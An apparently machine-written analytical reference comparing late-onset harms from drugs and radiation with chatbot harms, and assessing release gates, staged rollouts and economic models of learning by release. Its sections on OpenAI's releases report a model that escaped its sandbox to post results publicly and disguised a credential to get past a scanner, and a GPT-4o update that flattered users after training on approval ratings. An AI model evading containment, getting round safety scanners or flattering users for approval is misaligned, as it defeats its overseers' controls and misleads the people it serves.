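Fifty years after the warning about DES, researchers still don't know how long the cancer risk lasts. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born between 1947 and 1971 with women born earlier. It found higher rates of the cancer in most age groups between 40 and 69, but with wide margins of error. The researchers knew when each woman was born but not whether her mother had taken DES, and the medical records are often impossible to find. An AI company could avoid this problem cheaply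 by recording which users had which version of its product.

### A surrogate that passed its test

Early measurements have misled doctors too. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart signal a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors might expect a drug that suppresses them to save lives. According to *Flecainide How and When*, the FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1984 to suppress a related and more dangerous rhythm disturbance.

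A later trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats helped heart attack survivors live longer. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that doctors first tried the drugs on every patient, then enrolled only the 75% whose extra beats had decreased. All the participants had therefore passed the surrogate test before being randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of those taking flecainide or the similar drug encainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

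The drugs must have harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. The surrogate index can fail in the same way. The failure also depended on the type of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result to people with quite different heart conditions. A surrogate may work for one group of patients and fail for another.

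### Why radiation limits work against late cancers

A cancer caused by radiation can appear decades after exposure. Radiation protection nevertheless controls this risk with a cap. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the limits recommended by the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Workers may receive an average of up to 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and no more than 50 in any year. The limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

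One of the two limits for workers controls the speed of exposure, and the other controls its accumulation. Someone who receives 50 millisieverts in one year has used half of the five-year limit of 100, and can average only 12.5 a year over the other four. Kanwal and Tran's rule for preference change did not separate speed from accumulation in this way.

This cap works before anyone develops cancer because a worker's dose can be measured at once, with a badge or similar device, and the amount of cancer a given dose causes can be estimated from people exposed in the past, including survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* explains that the agency used such estimates in 1991 to set the limit for workers, so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would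 roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

Suppose that every 100 millisieverts adds half a percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. A worker who received the maximum dose every year for 40 years would accumulate 800 millisieverts, which would add 4 percentage points to that risk. That is a substantial increase, and the international commission says that limits alone are not enough. Any practice that exposes people to radiation must also have benefits that justify the exposure, and operators must reduce doses below the limits where they reasonably can. The benefits requirement would have ruled out DES after 1953.

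### The dispute over low doses

The calculation uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. This model is the basis for the American rule that operators must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already within the limits.

An executive order in May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the model and the rule. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticized the model as lacking a sound scientific basis. In July 2026 the commission proposed to drop the rule, which it considers subjective and overly cautious at very low doses. Fortune (2026) reports that operators would instead have to take stricter measures as a worker's dose approached the limit. The commission would keep its dose limits. It would also keep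 the no-threshold model but apply it more narrowly, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that the commission confirmed the science behind the model while abandoning the rule that follows from it. The criticism has merit, because if every dose carries some risk, reducing doses below the limit still prevents some cancers. The commission's best reply is that those reductions may cost more than they are worth, which could be true even if there is no safe threshold.

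Better data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few millisieverts it becomes far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. By Lehr's rule, with the illustrative risk above and a 20% baseline chance of dying of cancer, a study would need about 100,000 people per group to detect the effect of 100 millisieverts, and about 10 million per group to detect the effect of 10.

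Regulators have managed a late harm for decades without knowing exactly how the risk varies with dose, though they did need to know roughly how harmful larger doses are.

### What carries over to AI

A company can measure AI use as promptly as a badge measures radiation, by counting minutes or messages. But a millisievert also accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so that equal numbers represent roughly equal risks. Nobody has worked out similar weights for AI. In the trials described earlier, people who asked a chatbot for answers did worse afterward than people who asked it for hints, so an hour of asking for answers may do more damage than several hours of asking for hints.

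Radiation limits also apply to a person's total exposure from all regulated sources. But an AI company can see only the use of its own product, and a student who reaches the daily limit on one chatbot can open another.

The larger gap is the lack of a risk estimate. AI use has no agreed dose-response curve because no group of chatbot users has yet provided the kind of data that earlier exposed groups provided for radiation. Today's users could provide it, but only if researchers record how they use AI, test them for years and compare them with similar people who use it less.

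A chatbot's underlying model may change several times during a one-year study, so the results would hold only for harms that the versions have in common. Radiation and drugs don't change in this way. A millisievert means the same today as it did 30 years ago, and the rofecoxib that Merck sold in 2004 was the same compound it had sold in 1999.

Some features of these older systems can be copied with less data. Radiation rules set a much lower dose limit for the public than for workers, and about the same lower limit for the embryo of a pregnant worker. They set no limit for medical patients, because a limit could block a useful treatment. Similarly, a company could restrict emotional conversations for children without restricting an adult who needs AI to communicate. That choice depends mostly on who is vulnerable and who benefits.

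Two lessons from drug testing also apply well to AI. ICH E1 recommends longer studies when a related drug has caused late harm. By that standard, the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured over four weeks would justify longer studies of other friendly chatbots. The naproxen episode shows the danger of comparing a new product only with an existing one, such as a chatbot with its predecessor.

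### Drug-style surveillance for AI

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes adapting post-market drug surveillance to AI. Independent evaluators would first test systems with simulated users and expert panels, then monitor them continuously after release for harms that build up over months, such as dependency and lost skills. Williams and Scurrell believe that tests that only score a chatbot's outputs before release cannot detect these harms.

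The proposal's main addition to the drug model is a separate baseline for each of six stages of life. Longer sessions might be healthy engagement in an adult but a sign of dependency in a teenager, and an average over all users would hide the difference. For young adults, monitors would track how well people perform tasks unaided. Regulators would also combine many minor reports to detect gradual harm, instead of waiting for a serious incident.

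The proposal suits the problem better than incident counts do, but it has the weaknesses of drug surveillance and some of its own. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of schooling, income and other circumstances. Monitors could also mistake a difference between generations for an effect of age, since today's teenagers grew up with different technology from today's retirees. Nobody has fully validated the proposed measures of vulnerability.

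The fastest method in the rofecoxib studies, the case-crossover comparison, depended on features that most gradual AI harms lack. It suits a sudden event and an exposure that comes and goes. People took rofecoxib when they were in pain, and their heart attacks could be dated. A person who uses a chatbot every day has no period without it to serve as a comparison, and a slow loss of skill doesn't happen on a particular day.

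The British records also contained both the prescription and the heart attack. With AI, the company holds the record of use, while a school or an employer holds any evidence of lost skill, and neither can link the two without the other's cooperation and the user's consent. Many of these skills appear in no record because nobody tests them.

Surveillance could still help detect sudden or distinctive harms, such as psychiatric crises, much as a handful of unusual cancers revealed the harm caused by the drug DES. To detect a gradual loss of an ordinary skill, monitors would have to generate the evidence by regularly testing users without AI assistance and comparing them with people who don't use the product.

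## Whether a release gate can wait long enough

The drug guideline recommends that about 100 patients take a new long-term medicine for a year. The AI release gates whose length is known last days or weeks. The longer waits now under discussion are for examining a model, not for following its users.

### How long gates last

Apple's *App Store Connect Help* describes a seven-day phased release. An app update goes to 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally all of them. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days. But anyone can download the update manually during the release, so the cap doesn't limit exposure among the keenest users, who may also use the app most.

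A chatbot company can roll out a change faster because it can change the model on its own servers without updating the app. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on a Thursday and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the framework is voluntary, gives the government no authority to block a release, and offers national security agencies early access to the systems most capable of cyberattacks. The White House finalized the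 framework in August but has not published it, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is still unknown which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a longer wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal: after training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. The wait applies to this internal use, not to public release, and is meant to keep AI from accelerating its own development out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short even for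 that purpose.

| Gate or wait | Length | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 2 days, after a small trial | Full release |
| Apple's phased release | 7 days, plus a pause of up to 30 | Automatic updates |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | Use of a new model to improve later ones |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days | Public release, if the company agrees |
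| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to improve later ones |

A six-month onset is about 180 days, twice the longest of these waits. Longer waits alone would not be enough, because onset latency starts with a person's first exposure. A company that keeps a model from everyone for 90 days still has no evidence about its long-term users at the end. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, makes the general point that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it.

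### When the model changes before the harm appears

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a student who used ChatGPT for 26 weeks would have used three or four versions. Updates may be at least as frequent now, given that Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), but six weeks is a small part of the delay for a harm that takes six months to appear.

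A harm that appears in the sixth month still matters for the version now on sale if the versions share its cause. Lost writing practice probably has a shared cause, and students might hand over more of their writing to a version that writes better. A harm caused by a chatbot's tone is less likely to carry over, because one update can change the tone.

The company could get around this problem by randomizing a feature instead of a model version. For example, it could randomly choose which students get hints and which get answers, and keep each student in the same group while the underlying model changes. After six months it would have an estimate of the effect of giving answers, averaged over several models. That estimate would be more useful for the next release than a precise result about one discontinued model, though it would miss any harm that only one version caused.

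### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's gate and turned out to be a mistake. OpenAI says the gate had several parts. Automated tests measured personality, general usefulness and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

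The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. They were more likely to come back daily, according to New York Times reporting quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the gate included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

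Users began complaining almost immediately. The Times reported that when one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

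OpenAI's early explanation fits the argument about proxies. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI corrected the flattery quickly because it was obvious in single answers, which users could quote and mock. Milder flattery might have won the same approval in the A/B test without drawing public complaints. A longer test would not have helped by itself, because OpenAI was measuring approval and return visits, and both favored the flattering version. More weeks of the same data would probably have strengthened the case for releasing it.

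OpenAI's longer account also includes no measurement of how those few days affected anyone. The company acknowledged that such behavior can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it withdrew the update because of what the model said rather than what had happened to users. That was the right decision, and it suggests how a gate might act on a late harm before it appears. Experts who read a chatbot's answers can object to behavior that they expect to do damage later. Their judgment is a kind of surrogate that nobody has validated, but in this case it was better than the A/B test. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such grounds even when the A/B results look good.

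### A model whose failures were quick to see

A later OpenAI gate worked better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company first gave it to a limited number of its own staff under monitoring. In one internal test, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

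OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

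The company used its exposure cap well. It kept the cap in place while it looked for problems and, after fixing them, lifted it only partway. But conditions were unusually favorable for finding problems, because the model broke explicit rules within hours and the company had a record of each step. A record of a student's conversations with a chatbot would not show whether the student can still write without the chatbot. OpenAI's staff would also be a poor group to study for that loss of skill.

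Even here, the repair was incomplete. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the model's method, and several later record-setting entries on the same benchmark credited that method. OpenAI reported no harm from this, but the case shows that something can spread too quickly for a rollback to undo.

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. A company releases a system gradually, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. The argument for it is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. In an earlier document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI argued that because AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current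 one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

Both episodes support part of this argument. OpenAI's existing tests missed the flattery and the sandbox escape, but both became apparent soon afterward in use.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts the strategy for current systems if companies take proper precautions. But he objects that a new model can differ so much from the last one that the old precautions stop working. The long-running model is a mild example. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of the sandbox, so experience with them gave little warning. He argues that iterative deployment is valuable only if a company uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also thinks a company can be bolder in a closed release than in an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

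A more mundane difficulty with late harm is that the company learns about it after releasing newer versions. With the study chatbot's 34-week lag and a new version every ten weeks, the company would learn what the first version did to its users while the fourth was in use. It could still learn from the harm, but three more versions would have gone out with the same fault. OpenAI's case is therefore strong for faults that appear within one release cycle and much weaker for those that take several.

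### Two economic models of when to release

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies the same disagreement using an economic model in which a planner decides how widely to release AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. The planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

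Gans assumes that people discover the harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If everyone uses AI in the first period, the planner knows by the end of it whether AI is harmful. Suppose also that adoption is reversible, so the planner can withdraw a harmful AI. The expected value of releasing it to everyone is then

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, which people receive only if AI has proved harmless. Release pays if the total is above zero, which means that

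μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. A planner who cannot learn would release AI only if μ were below b/d, or 0.33. When μ is between these two figures, a planner who can learn accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

(The 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the threshold to 0.90. That must be a misprint, because at μ = 0.90 Gans's own expression for the value of release comes to about −1.6. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), draws the same general conclusion as the draft, that learning by doing favors faster adoption.)

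The model can be extended to late harm. This extension is original to this reference. Suppose that the harm does damage from the start but takes three periods to discover, and that one more period follows. The value of release becomes

(b − μd)(1 + δ + δ²) + δ³(1 − μ)b,

and the threshold falls from 0.49 to 0.39. Delay weakens the case for learning by release, because the planner pays for three periods of possible damage and uses the knowledge for only one.

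Learning is worth more when the knowledge will be used for longer, so someone who expects to use it for decades can reasonably accept more risk to obtain it. If AI stays in use indefinitely after the discovery, the threshold still falls with delay, from 0.83 when discovery takes one period to 0.65 when it takes three.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, a new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some of the industries that have adopted it by then can't switch back. People learn about the danger over time, no matter how few of them use the technology. They can therefore learn by waiting, without suffering the damage, so the best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up once disaster looks unlikely.

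Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example is very cautious. It assumes a 20% chance of eventual disaster, an average of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because in their model more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. They say that their conclusions depend on the assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously.

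For the study chatbot, Gans correctly assumes that nobody will discover the loss of writing skill unless people use the chatbot, but Acemoglu and Lensman have the better case on reversibility. They give the example that once secondary schools adopt language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but withdrawing the study chatbot would not give students back the months of writing practice they missed. Adoption is reversible in Gans's sense only if the harm ends when people stop using the product.

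Gans also considers irreversible adoption, and there his model supports an exposure cap. With the same numbers as before and a one-period delay, full release is best if μ is below about 0.21. From there up to about 0.37, the best choice is to release AI to only part of the population and expand if no harm appears. (The draft's formula puts the upper limit at 0.42, but near that limit the expected value of a partial release is negative, so the planner would do better to release nothing.)

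### Why silence before onset is not evidence of safety

Both models treat the absence of bad news as good news. The longer AI goes without visible harm, the more confident the planner becomes that it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product is harmful after t quiet weeks is

μS(t) / (μS(t) + 1 − μ),

where S(t) is the probability that a harmful product would have shown nothing by then. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that disaster could strike at any moment, so S(t) starts to fall immediately. With a late harm, S(t) stays at 1 until onset. The formula then gives back μ, the original estimate, however many people have used the product.

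The table applies the formula to a product with a 30% chance of being harmful. The middle column shows the results if a harm could come to light at any time, after eight weeks on average. The last column shows the results if the harm follows the study chatbot's schedule, starting at 26 weeks and certain to be detected by week 34.

| Time in use with no sign of harm | Chance of harm, if it could come to light at any time | Chance of harm, if it starts late |
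|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 27% | 30% |
| 30 days | 20% | 30% |
| 90 days | 8% | 30% |
| 26 weeks | 2% | 30% |
| 34 weeks | Under 1% | 0% |

A regulator who used the middle column for a late harm would believe after 90 days that the risk had fallen by nearly three quarters, when it had not changed. This mistake matters for any rule that widens access as weeks pass without observed harm, including the staged-rollout algorithm described earlier.

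Usually nobody knows which column applies. If the two kinds of harm are equally likely, the chance of harm after 90 days with none observed is about 20%. It can't fall below about 18% before week 26, because until then the absence of observed harm can rule out only the harms that would have appeared early. A company could therefore state in its release decision which harms its trial was long enough to detect, and leave its estimate of the others unchanged.

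### What waiting costs

People can miss large benefits while a gate is closed. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An eight-month delay is a real loss for a product with a good chance of being safe and useful, and some of that loss would be permanent for a medical or educational tool.

People lose less from the wait when a company is only updating an existing product, because they can keep using the old version and miss only the improvement. Gould and Bostock note a similar effect in Amodei's proposal, where AI research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. A long gate also doesn't have to slow the pace of updates. If a company finishes a version every ten weeks and tests each for 34 weeks on a separate group, it would run three or four tests at once and still release a version every ten weeks, though each would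 be about eight months old.

Some updates make a product safer, and the gate would delay those too. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots handled conversations about suicide much better in 2025 than in 2024. A sensible gate would let a company fix a known danger immediately and apply the long wait to changes that could create a new one, such as a warmer personality or a feature that writes whole essays. Companies would have an incentive to describe every change as a fix, so someone else would have to check those claims.

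Competition is probably the greatest obstacle. If a company holds back its study chatbot and half the students who wanted it turn to an equally harmful rival, the gate prevents only half the harm, and the company loses those customers. The Times reported that in October 2025, soon after the GPT-4o episode, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that users were not connecting with the new, safer version. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

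Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt too early whenever they bear only part of the damage. In their model, a tax equal to the damage companies don't bear would correct this, if regulators knew the damage in each industry. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that taxes would be enough, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public about the risks and a regulator can't observe what they believe. They instead propose a two-stage rule in which the regulator either allows a release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. A rule that applies to every company would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one to wait, at least among companies the regulator can reach.

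### Between full release and waiting

The proposal by Guerreiro and colleagues exposes a weakness in Gans's case for speed. Gans makes the chance of discovering a harm depend on the share of the whole population that uses AI. But by Lehr's rule, about 3,900 users and a comparison group of the same size are enough to detect the study chatbot's harm once it appears. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, too, a test of some minimum size is certain to produce information, and that size may be a tiny part of the population.

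If a small early cohort can show whether AI is safe, the planner doesn't have to release it to everyone to find out. The next table, also original to this reference, compares the two choices using the extended version of Gans's model, with three periods before discovery and one after. It leaves out the cohort's own small gains and losses. Releasing nothing is worth zero.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Value of release to everyone at once | Value of testing a cohort first |
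|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 45% | −0.55 | 0.40 |

With a cohort available, immediate release is the better choice only if μ is below b/d, or 0.33, which is the threshold for a planner who learns nothing. There is no longer any range in which Gans would accept an expected loss for the sake of learning. If adoption is irreversible, the threshold falls to 0.28, or to 0.12 if AI stays in use indefinitely. But when the probability of harm is only 20%, the cohort-first policy gives up almost two thirds of the value, so a long gate makes sense only for products that people have a specific reason to suspect.

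Gans seems to favor something similar in practice. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, he argues for more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause in AI development, to identify harms early enough to limit the damage.

The cohort doesn't always have to finish before everyone else starts. Suppose that 3,900 people begin using the study chatbot eight weeks before its general release. The harm appears among them in week 26, and the company detects and fixes it by week 34. By then the first public users have had the chatbot for 26 weeks. If the harm requires 26 weeks of continued use, the correction arrives just in time for all of them.

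| Policy | People harmed if a short exposure is enough | People harmed if it takes 26 weeks of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| General release at once | 680,000 | 160,000 |
| Cohort starts eight weeks earlier | 520,000 | About 80 |
| Cohort finishes its 34 weeks first | About 80 | About 80 |

For harms that need continued use, the head start only has to cover the time needed for detection and repair, not the whole delay. Eight weeks is slightly less than the wait that Amodei proposes for a different purpose. So a release gate of realistic length could prevent a large part of some late harms, if companies used the time to start following users.

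A head start works only if harm is detected quickly. No practical head start could cover a detection lag of years, like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study. If a short exposure is enough to cause lasting harm, a head start does little, and only the full wait protects the public.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that companies will limit a release to learn about its risks. Such a release reveals late harm only if the people in it resemble the eventual users and someone tests them months later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to test a new model. Volunteers can report strange behavior quickly, but they may differ from ordinary users in how much they already rely on AI. A random sample of the people who want the product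 would be more representative.

Guerreiro and colleagues also model early results too optimistically for harms that appear late. They let the full effects of AI emerge over time, but assume the short-run effect equals the long-run effect plus a random error that averages zero. When harm is delayed, early results underestimate it every time. A regulator following their two-stage rule would therefore approve too many products unless the test lasted beyond the harm's likely onset.

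Small cohorts also miss rare harms and effects that depend on how many people use the product, and nobody can learn much about these without wide use. Gans makes a version of this argument about education, where AI may demotivate students at first by making assessment harder but could eventually give them new, personalized ways to learn. A small early trial could lead a regulator to reject it wrongly.

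A compromise is to vary the wait by setting. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk industries adopt a new technology freely while the riskiest ones wait until a set date. The study chatbot could go on sale to adults who already write well, while schools waited for results from a randomly chosen group of schools that had started earlier. The other schools would wait perhaps one academic year. Their wait would have to end when the tests were complete, since a year in which no students used the chatbot would teach the regulator nothing new.
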